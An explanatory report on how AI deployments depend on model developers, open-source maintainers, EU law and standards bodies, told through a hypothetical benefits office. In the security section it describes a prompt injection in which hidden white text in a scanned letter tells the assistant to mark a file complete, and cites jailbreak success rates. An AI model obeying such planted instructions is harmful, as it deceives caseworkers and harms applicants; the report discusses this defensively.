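A model's host and developer can have different timetables even when they are the same company. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models that business customers could use for delayed, discounted requests, more than a month after Google began rerouting requests for it on its other API. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked Google why one of its pages gave a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for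 a model and another gave none. Google Cloud also blocks new access to a model one month before retirement, which could shut out an office that has finished testing the model but not yet started using it.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to replace. OpenAI's API retires them together with their base model, while Microsoft has a separate schedule for those on Azure. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs there, including to repeat their fine-tuning on a successor model. The benefits office would still have its past decisions, but it would need another supplier, or a special arrangement with OpenAI, to train a model on them again.

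A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement about their development and any preferences they have about future models, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Preserving the weights keeps that possible, but it doesn't help customers whose requests to a retired model fail in the meantime. Some OpenAI customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask the sales team.

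### Measuring whether a model behaves differently

A deployer can compare two versions by giving both the same typical inputs and checking the answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes between versions with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and sensitive questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

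Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt, can change without a loss of capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt. The first version of the paper had tested the model only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested composite numbers and concluded that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version "composite".

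Chen and his colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their 500 primes. On this larger set, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the June result looks like guesswork, but the March version must have been doing something better. The apparent decline in programming was mostly due to formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which stopped it from running directly. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version.

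For the benefits office, the distinction matters mainly because it affects how hard the repair is. If its program needs a plain list and the model adds formatting marks, the assistant breaks, however capable the model is. A programmer can fix that in an afternoon, perhaps by rewording the instructions. If the new model can't read handwritten rent receipts that the old one could, the office needs a different model.

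More recent work focuses on detecting unannounced changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked whether hosts of Meta's open-weight Llama models were serving the versions Meta had published. Because a model can answer the same question in many ways, they sent the same prompts repeatedly to each host's API and to a reference copy, then tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Of 31 APIs, 11 gave answers that differed from the reference copy's. Hosts may have compressed the model to save memory, for example, which does not necessarily make it worse for a given task. Still, a deployer that chose an open-weight model for its stability might have been using a slightly different model from the start.

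*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one, and some APIs return some of these probabilities. The method requests a single token at regular intervals and tests whether the average probabilities have moved. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse, so the office would still need its own test on case files.

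That test has become harder to repeat exactly. Chen and his colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, close to zero. Anthropic removed this setting from the API version it introduced in October 2026, and its newer models reject non-standard values under earlier versions too. A tester now has to ask each question several times to distinguish a real change from random variation.

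### What revalidation costs

Running the test questions is the quickest part of revalidating an assistant on a new model version. Before it switches, the benefits office might also run 500 old case files through the new version, ask experienced caseworkers to judge the answers that differ, check that applications in other languages do not fare worse, reword its instructions and then repeat all of these checks. If this takes three months and the office has to switch versions every twelve months, revalidating takes up a quarter of every year, and any improvement in the assistant comes only from the supplier's new model.

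That calculation slightly favors the developer. If the twelve months run from the model's release and the office begins validation that day, three months pass before the first caseworker uses the model, leaving nine months of use. The office then has to validate a successor every nine months, so it spends a third of its time on validation. If validation took six months, only six months of use would remain, and the office would be validating models continuously.

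Twelve months is a realistic lifespan to assume for some models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5 will shut down after sixteen months. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, with only eight weeks on Google's developer API, would have been gone before the office finished testing it.

The notice period determines when the work has to begin. With six months' notice, the office can wait for the announcement, finish in three months and have three to spare. With 60 days, it has to start about a month before the announcement, using the earliest retirement date as its guide, and hope that the developer has already released the replacement it will recommend. Short notice causes the most trouble for tools whose mistakes are most serious, because they need more testing. A tool that suggests titles for blog posts needs only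 an hour.

### Who answers for a change in law

A new version can also shift legal responsibility. The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk AI system on its provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits are high-risk. An assistant that only looks for missing documents might not be, because it performs a narrow preparatory task, but it would become high-risk if the office also let it assess entitlement.

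Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot.

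The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Once these rules apply, the benefits office will be the provider from the start if its own staff wrote the application, and it will have to judge whether each new model counts as a substantial modification. If it bought the assistant from a contractor, the contractor is the provider. But if the office then replaces a retiring model itself, in a way the contractor did not plan for in its assessment, the office could take over the contractor's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and a new conformity assessment. A small office might not realise that it had taken on these duties.

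Rerouting by the model's developer fits these rules less well, because neither the office nor the contractor has changed anything and the developer is not the provider of the benefits system. On the most natural reading, the contractor remains responsible because its system must continue to meet the requirements. Article 25 also requires the contractor to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A sensible agreement would include notice of new versions, but a contractor with a few dozen customers might not be able to get such a clause from OpenAI or Google.

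Fine-tuning seldom makes a deployer the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the indicative threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a benefits office would use.

Under the Act, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has developed this idea further. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the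 FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might, for example, get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test images. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours too, it would have to apply again.

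Such a plan only works if the manufacturer controls the updates. A manufacturer whose device relied on another company's API could not follow its protocol if that company replaced the model before the tests were complete. Deployers could still use the idea in their contracts. The benefits office might let its supplier change the model freely if the new version passes an agreed test on old case files, and require the supplier to keep the old version running if the new one fails.

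### Stability and security fixes

Because revalidation is so expensive, the office has a strong reason to keep a tested version for as long as it can. But an old model also keeps its weaknesses, and attackers have had longer to study them. An applicant could submit a scanned letter with a hidden line of white text instructing the assistant to report the file as complete. If the developer trains its next model to ignore such instructions, the office does not benefit until it switches.

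Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 with a well-known jailbreak and questions it ought to refuse. The March version answered 78% of the questions and the June version 31%. The June update, whose formatting marks broke programs, also made the model considerably harder to abuse. A deployer that had stayed on the March version would have avoided the formatting problem but remained more vulnerable to the jailbreak.

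Adding a filter against a known attack is faster than training a new model and leaves most answers unchanged, but the office will see any wrongly blocked request as a change in behaviour. A reasonable contract might let the supplier tighten filters immediately and tell customers afterwards, but require a period in which both versions are available before a change to the weights takes effect. The office could then send real applications to both versions and compare the results before relying on the new one.

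How long a security fix can safely wait depends a good deal on whose text the model reads. An assistant that reads letters from thousands of strangers needs the fix sooner than one that summarises staff meeting minutes.

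## Maintainers of the open-source software that AI systems run on

A benefits office that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can continue using the model after the developer retires it. But the office also needs software to load the weights into a chip's memory and turn a caseworker's question into calculations. Most of that software is open source, and its maintainers decide what the next version contains.

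AI systems rely heavily on four open-source projects. The PyTorch framework carries out the calculations inside a model. Transformers is a library of ready-made model definitions that lets programmers load a new model in a few lines of code. vLLM serves one model to many users at once, and llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers, including laptops.

### What maintainers decide

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only people with write access can merge it into the official code. vLLM's *Governance Process* requires approval from at least one committer, the project's term for a maintainer with that access. The lead maintainers can merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly, and can override a failed automatic test if the failure is unrelated to the change. If the project declines a company's change, the company can still run it in its own copy of the code, but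 may have to redo the work for every new release.

Maintainers also set the roadmap. vLLM's project leads publish one every quarter, and reviewers may give less attention to topics that are not on it. If a chip maker's improvements wait six months for a review, its chips run models more slowly than they could during that time, even if no maintainer rejects the improvements.

A project needs release keys to issue a release. These are the passwords, tokens or signing keys that identify the release as genuine. An automated build system often holds them, so anyone who can change the build instructions may also be able to publish a release. At PyTorch, a new maintainer of builds and automated testing needs at least six accepted changes to that part of the code, one of them in the past six months, and the support of the current maintainers.

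Most Python software reaches users through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry in which each name belongs to one project. When a script installs "vllm" from PyPI, it downloads whatever the holders of that name have uploaded. PyPI's administrators can block a package, but they do not check every release before people install it.

People who discover a security flaw usually report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers judge how serious it is and decide when to publish a fix and whether to fix older versions too. If they fix only the newest version, a deployer still using an older one must either upgrade and test its system again or keep running software with a publicly known flaw.

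Finally, maintainers can end support. PyTorch (2026) lists several "sunsetted" modules, including TorchServe, which companies used for serving models, and TorchTune, a tool for fine-tuning. Installed copies still run, but their users can't count on anyone to fix them. All the named maintainers of TorchText, a library for processing text, have emeritus status, so a user who reports a bug there may wait a long time, even though the module isn't listed as sunsetted.

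### How a change reaches the caseworker

Suppose vLLM sometimes drops the last page of a very long document, and an engineer at a cloud company writes a fix. Automated tests run, and a committer reviews the change and merges it the same day. So far the fix exists only in the official code. The project releases a new version about every two weeks, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, so ten days might pass before the fixed package appears on PyPI.

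The benefits office's contractor then builds a new container image, a bundle that holds the application, vLLM and the other libraries they need. If the build instructions ask for the latest version of vLLM, the next build includes the correction and everything else that changed in the release. If they specify a fixed version, vLLM stays the same until somebody edits the number. If the office takes three months to validate a release, vLLM's maintainers will have issued about six more in the meantime.

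The libraries also depend on each other. vLLM uses both PyTorch and Transformers, and each vLLM release works with particular versions of them. An office that wants a small fix in PyTorch may have to wait until vLLM's maintainers adopt the new PyTorch version, and may then have to update all three libraries to get it. If the office uses an API instead, the host chooses the versions and the office seldom learns which ones are running.

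### Who employs the maintainers

| Project | Employers of the main maintainers | Who holds the name and repository | Who has the last word on technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta in large part, also Nvidia and smaller firms | Linux Foundation | Core maintainers, then the lead core maintainer |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's maintainers |
| vLLM | Inferact, Red Hat and others | Linux Foundation | Five lead maintainers |
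| llama.cpp | Hugging Face | The repository belongs to ggml-org, the project's own organisation on GitHub | Georgi Gerganov, who started it, and his team |

PyTorch began at Meta, but its maintainers hold their positions as individuals. When PyTorch announced two new core maintainers, five of the seven worked for Meta, one for Nvidia and one for Fireworks.ai, a company that hosts models. According to the announcement, maintainers keep their positions if they change jobs. The project's leader, Soumith Chintala (2025), announced that he was leaving both Meta and PyTorch. PyTorch's list of maintainers still showed him as lead in April 2026. On 2 May the core maintainers elected Alban Desmaison to replace him, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*.

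The rule on job changes protects a maintainer's position from an employer, but an employer still decides how its staff spend their working hours and can also own the tools used to add code. According to PyTorch's documentation for version 2.1, the final step of adding code ran through Facebook's infrastructure, and only Facebook employees could trigger it. An outsider with the right to approve a change therefore still needed someone at Facebook to complete it.

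vLLM came out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026 several of its creators founded Inferact to commercialise it, with $150 million from investors who valued the new company at $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Inferact Launched*, present their mission as growing vLLM and making it cheaper and faster to run models. Three of vLLM's five lead maintainers are among the founders who signed that text. If the five ever split over a feature that Inferact would rather sell than give away, its founders could outvote the other two. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and the project's rules give committer status to individuals rather than companies, as PyTorch's do.

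llama.cpp's maintainers joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* promises Gerganov's team "full autonomy and leadership" over technical direction, with long-term resources from the company. Users may benefit from having both projects under one employer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, hoped that closer work with Transformers would let new models run in llama.cpp's format as soon as they come out.

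### How the PyTorch Foundation divides authority

In 2022, Meta handed PyTorch over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium for open-source software. Meta announced that AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia would join it on the board of the new PyTorch Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation has since taken in other projects, starting with vLLM and DeepSpeed, which its Technical Advisory Council accepted in May 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). It now hosts six, including Safetensors, a common file format for model weights.

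The 1 January 2026 version of the foundation's charter is part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*. A governing board controls the budget, elects officers and manages the brand. Each company that pays for Platinum membership, the highest class, appoints one board member. Gold members get one representative for every three members, and Silver members one for every ten, up to a maximum of three. The board may not take part in technical management, and it cannot change the code's licence, the rules for contributions or how people become maintainers.

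The charter makes one large exception by letting the board remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer with four fifths of its votes, or eight members on a board of ten. PyTorch's governance rules state that no person or company can "buy their way into" the project's technical guidance. This is a fair description of everyday decisions, but the companies that pay for board seats can jointly dismiss the person who settles the hardest ones. The core maintainers can also dismiss the lead, with a 75% majority. Meta's five out of seven in the earlier announcement, about 71%, would have fallen just short.

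Under the charter, the Technical Advisory Council mostly coordinates the hosted projects, recommends where the board should spend money and votes on which projects get a seat, although PyTorch Foundation calls it the foundation's "technical governing body". Each platinum member and the technical body of each participating project appoint one representative. The council does not merge code, and it has no say when two PyTorch maintainers disagree about a feature.

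PyTorch has three levels of maintainers. Module maintainers approve changes to their own part of the code, and core maintainers can veto any of their decisions. The lead core maintainer confirms or removes core maintainers and makes the decision when they cannot agree.

The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks and the money, and must approve any change to the charter. When a project joins, its maintainers transfer its assets but continue to run it, according to PyTorch Foundation. Inferact's founders can therefore leave vLLM, start a competing product and hire most of the other maintainers, but they can't take the vLLM name. Contributors to PyTorch keep the copyright in their own code and publish it under a permissive licence, so neither Meta nor the foundation could withdraw the versions people already use.

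### How many people share the work

A project with hundreds of contributors may still have only one person who understands a particular part. The number of named owners for each part is a rough measure of this, and vLLM's *Committers* lists them. In late November 2026, vLLM had 61 active committers and divided its own code into 48 areas, not counting separate projects such as the one for Huawei's Ascend chips. Eleven areas had a single owner, and one, the connection to the scheduling software Ray, had none.

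Security was among the eleven, and a second person who used to work on it is now on the list of 18 former committers. Five people shared responsibility for automated testing, builds and releases, including Simon Mo, a founder of Inferact. Support for Google's TPU chips had one owner, while support for AMD's chips had five.

The count has weaknesses. It gives a small utility the same weight as the core of the engine, and it ignores the help committers give each other outside their own areas. It also relies on the project to keep its lists current, but one of the twelve project leads in vLLM's governance document appears among the former committers. The share of recent changes that each person wrote or approved would better measure how much work would stop if someone left. Still, a deployer that runs vLLM on TPUs can see from the count that it depends for repairs largely on one volunteer or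 employee whom it has probably never met.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, which employs the main maintainers of Transformers and llama.cpp. Nvidia gave the price as $12,930,300,000. About $1 billion of this is equity meant to keep staff at the company, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of only about $150 million, so it is very unlikely that Nvidia is buying the company for its current earnings.

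The attraction is more likely to be Hugging Face's platform, the website from which most deployers download open-weight models. It distributes more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use it. Nvidia is the largest contributor, with over 500 models.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and keep supporting competing clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy through it. He also wrote that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached him. This was a big change for Delangue, who had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

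Critics mostly expect Nvidia to do something subtler than ban other companies' chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that some worry Nvidia will make models run fastest on its own hardware. Other chip makers use Hugging Face to test and improve their products, and may now hesitate to rely on it. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) adds that Nvidia will be able to see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download, possibly before its competitors notice.

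Nvidia has a good reason to keep the platform open. Every new open-weight model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them, so driving developers away would hurt its main business. But this gives it little reason to help AMD. If Hugging Face's engineers spent a bit less time on AMD's chips each quarter, Nvidia would break none of Huang's promises, and an outsider would struggle to prove that anything had changed. This matters particularly for llama.cpp, which many people use to avoid buying expensive Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face promised Gerganov's team its autonomy about six months before agreeing to the sale.

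The purchase still needs approval from regulators. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. According to The Indian Express, the deal may well pass in the United States, and Europe is the main uncertainty. Regulators could also turn some of Huang's promises into binding conditions, which would let AMD and other competitors complain to them if Nvidia broke those conditions.

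A deployer can easily reduce its dependence on Hugging Face by saving a copy of the weights it uses. If its servers instead download the weights from Hugging Face every time they restart, each restart depends on the platform, no matter who owns it.

### A bad release of LiteLLM

Outsiders can also obtain a project's release keys. LiteLLM, a library maintained by the start-up BerriAI, lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. In March 2026 attackers obtained credentials that let them publish on PyPI under LiteLLM's name. They uploaded two malicious versions, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. PyPI accepted the uploads because the credentials were valid.

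PyPI's administrators blocked the package within about three hours. BerriAI replaced its credentials and held back new releases while it checked its systems, then published a clean version. People who had installed the bad versions still had to find and replace every key the attackers might have seen themselves, including the API keys for their models.

A benefits office that had pinned its LiteLLM version the month before would have been safe, while one that always installed the latest release could have had its keys stolen within hours. This is a strong argument for waiting a few days before installing a routine update. With an urgent security fix, however, the office has to trust the maintainers and install it quickly, because attackers can study the published fix to learn what it repairs.

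### What a fork can and cannot replace

Defenders of open source often argue that maintainers cannot abuse their position for long, because anyone who dislikes their decisions can start a fork, a copy that others develop and control. A fork copies all the code and usually the full history of changes, and the original maintainers can't prevent it. vLLM's maintainers say they design the software to be easy to fork, since one codebase can't cover every use.

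A fork does not come with the original project's maintainers, and they are the hardest part to replace. PyTorch received 4,415 changes in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly fifty a day. A fork's developers have to review and adopt these changes, write their own or fall behind. They also have to keep the fork compatible with everything around it. vLLM supports many important new models on the day they are released, and a fork that needs an extra month for each will lose the users who want them.

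A fork of PyTorch or vLLM also needs a new name, because the Linux Foundation holds both trademarks. The original project keeps its entry on PyPI, so existing installation scripts will fetch the original until somebody edits them, and users who never hear of the fork will keep using the original.

Valkey shows that a fork can succeed. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that many web and AI applications use for fast temporary storage, adopted a licence that restricted cloud companies from selling it as a service. Within days, several of Redis's long-standing contributors started Valkey from the last open version. The Linux Foundation hosted it, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed it, and several Linux distributions replaced Redis with it. Valkey had experienced contributors from the start and backers large enough to move many users at once. Redis returned to an open-source licence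 in May 2025.

In July 2023, Hugging Face added restrictions on commercial hosting to the licence for Text Generation Inference, its software for serving models. Preemo, a small AI company, forked the last version without those restrictions, but few outside programmers joined and work on the fork soon stopped. Hugging Face restored the open licence in April 2024, probably more because of competition from projects such as vLLM than because of Preemo. It later stopped developing the software beyond minor repairs and recommended alternatives to its users, including vLLM and llama.cpp.

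These cases suggest that the right to fork protects users mainly when large companies want the same thing. Amazon and Google had their own reasons to support a fork of Redis. If vLLM's maintainers dropped a chip that only a few public offices use, cloud companies would probably not fund a fork, and an office with two programmers could not maintain one for long. The office could keep using the last version that supports the chip while it looked for new hardware, but it would get no further security fixes.

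## Standards and protocols

A maintainer decides what goes into one piece of software, but a technical standard or protocol can set the same requirement for thousands of separately built systems. Some have force because a law refers to them. Others have force because so many programs follow them that a program that didn't would have few others to connect to.

If the benefits office lets its assistant assess who is entitled to housing support, the EU's AI Act will require the office to have a quality management system, and a European standard describes what such a system should contain. If the office also lets the assistant look up case files by itself, the assistant and the filing software will need a protocol, a shared technical format that lets separately built programs work together.

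### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. Two private organisations write the AI standards: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21.

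The procedure began on 22 May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards. The Commission replaced this request with an amended one in 2025. By late 2026 only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, had gone through the whole procedure.

A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, authorities and associations. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but according to the Commission they do not vote or help with the drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

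The draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the *prEN 18286* entry in iTeh Standards' online catalogue. During an enquiry, anyone can send comments and the national bodies vote. They normally vote again on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the two organisations would skip this second, formal vote on urgent AI standards if the enquiry had a positive outcome, and deal with the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves months, but if the enquiry reveals a real mistake, providers could still follow the uncorrected text, with legal protection, until the next version appears.

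EN 18286 seems to have had its second vote, because iTeh Standards recorded that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. National bodies' votes are weighted by the size of their countries, and since 2022 EU law has reserved the main decisions on requested standards for bodies from the EU and its closest partner states. An American company with a German subsidiary can therefore send an expert through DIN, but it can't vote on the result.

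CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, but it would have no special legal effect until the Commission checked that the text accurately reflected the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, nearly three years and five months after the first request.

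Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a standard cited in this way has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not. A provider may use another method, but must then convince the authorities that the method is good enough.

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". A benefits office that followed the standard would have a strong answer if an inspector asked who approves a new model version and where the records are, but not if the inspector asked whether the assistant overlooks more documents from applicants who write poor German.

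For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the standards also affect who assesses the product. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards may do its own assessment. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. Providers of systems for public benefits assess their own systems either way, so the office would gain less from the standards than a maker of face recognition software.

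### What was ready by late 2026

A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development (drafts carry the prefix "prEN"). The count overstates the committee's progress, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which helps a provider prove that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

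| Subject | Document | Start of enquiry | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 30 October 2025 | July 2026; cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | May 2026 | Still a draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 7 May 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
| Logging, the automatic recording of events | prEN 18229-1 | 28 May 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |

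The dates in iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* are plans, and such plans have proved both too late and too early. The same catalogue once listed the quality management standard for January 2027, but it came out half a year earlier. The enquiry on the logging draft was due on 12 February 2025 and started more than fifteen months later.

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard had been cited by then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include decisions on essential public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The regulation attributes the heavier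 than expected burden of compliance partly to the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the start of the duties depend on whether standards and other support were available, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and the Commission again needs three months to cite it, providers will have about three months before December, which is as long as the benefits office needs just to test a new model version.

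A high-risk system already in use when the Act's requirements for it take effect has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply eventually even without such a change. An office that expects to replace its model in early 2028 therefore has reason to ask beforehand whether the replacement would count as a significant change. If it would, the developer's decision to retire the old model could make all the office's other duties under the Act apply sooner.

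Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if, for example, CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver a text that does not adequately protect fundamental rights. Following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

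The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In its answers to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it was concerned about the delays but was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient. Guidance would help an office understand its duties but would not carry the legal presumption. To produce common specifications, the Commission would also need people who can write testable rules for AI systems, and many of them already sit on JTC 21.

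After citation, member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If it withdrew the reference, providers that had relied on the standard would have to show compliance another way, though the withdrawal itself would not switch off any system. A standards body has similarly indirect influence over systems in use, because it can revise the standard. Once the Commission cites the new version in place of the old, everyone who followed the old one has to do more work to show compliance.

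### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a study of JTC 21 in January 2025. The committee does not publish its members' employers, so the group compiled its own list. Of the 143 members it examined, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. It found four people each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

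The group later complained to the Ombudsman that large companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied with a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. In those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Both counts could be roughly right, because a self-employed consultant may count as a consultancy on one list and as an independent on the other, and the questionnaire relied on people to describe their own interests.

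Neither count measures influence very well. These committees work by consensus, so an expert who attends every meeting for two years and writes the first draft has more effect than three experts who only read the final draft. Companies can pay for that time more easily than charities can. The environmental organisation entitled to take part, for instance, mostly follows the AI work without contributing to technical discussions. But Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group.

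The Commission also defended industry's role on principle, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and that private companies are the main users of the result. The argument has some merit, because the Commission's own checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and people who have never built an AI system would find it hard to write such tests. It is weaker for questions that only look technical. An engineer can explain how to measure the difference in error rates between two groups of applicants, but has no special authority to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

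Outsiders have had trouble checking how the committee settles such questions. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered a question about the missing minutes and participant lists by citing the standards organisations' principle of transparency and their code of conduct. That code forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested documents on the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held none. Some of its officials could log in to the committee's online folders, but these listed only the national body that had appointed each expert.

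The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission reads the judgments narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can therefore remain confidential. Under this interpretation, people may read a standard once it applies to them, but not the discussions that explain why it is stricter on some points than others.

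The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to do more about transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission. By then, EN 18286 had been in force for six weeks.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

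Two international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, which gave many companies a standard for managing AI before Europe finished its own. The standard describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An accredited auditor can inspect an organisation and certify that it meets the standard. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI services.

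The Commission examined whether such a certificate satisfies Article 17 and decided that it doesn't, because the standard and the Act differ in purpose and in what they mean by risk. ISO standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A benefits office could manage the risk of bad publicity well, with complete records and regular reviews, and still wrongly refuse support to a hundred families.

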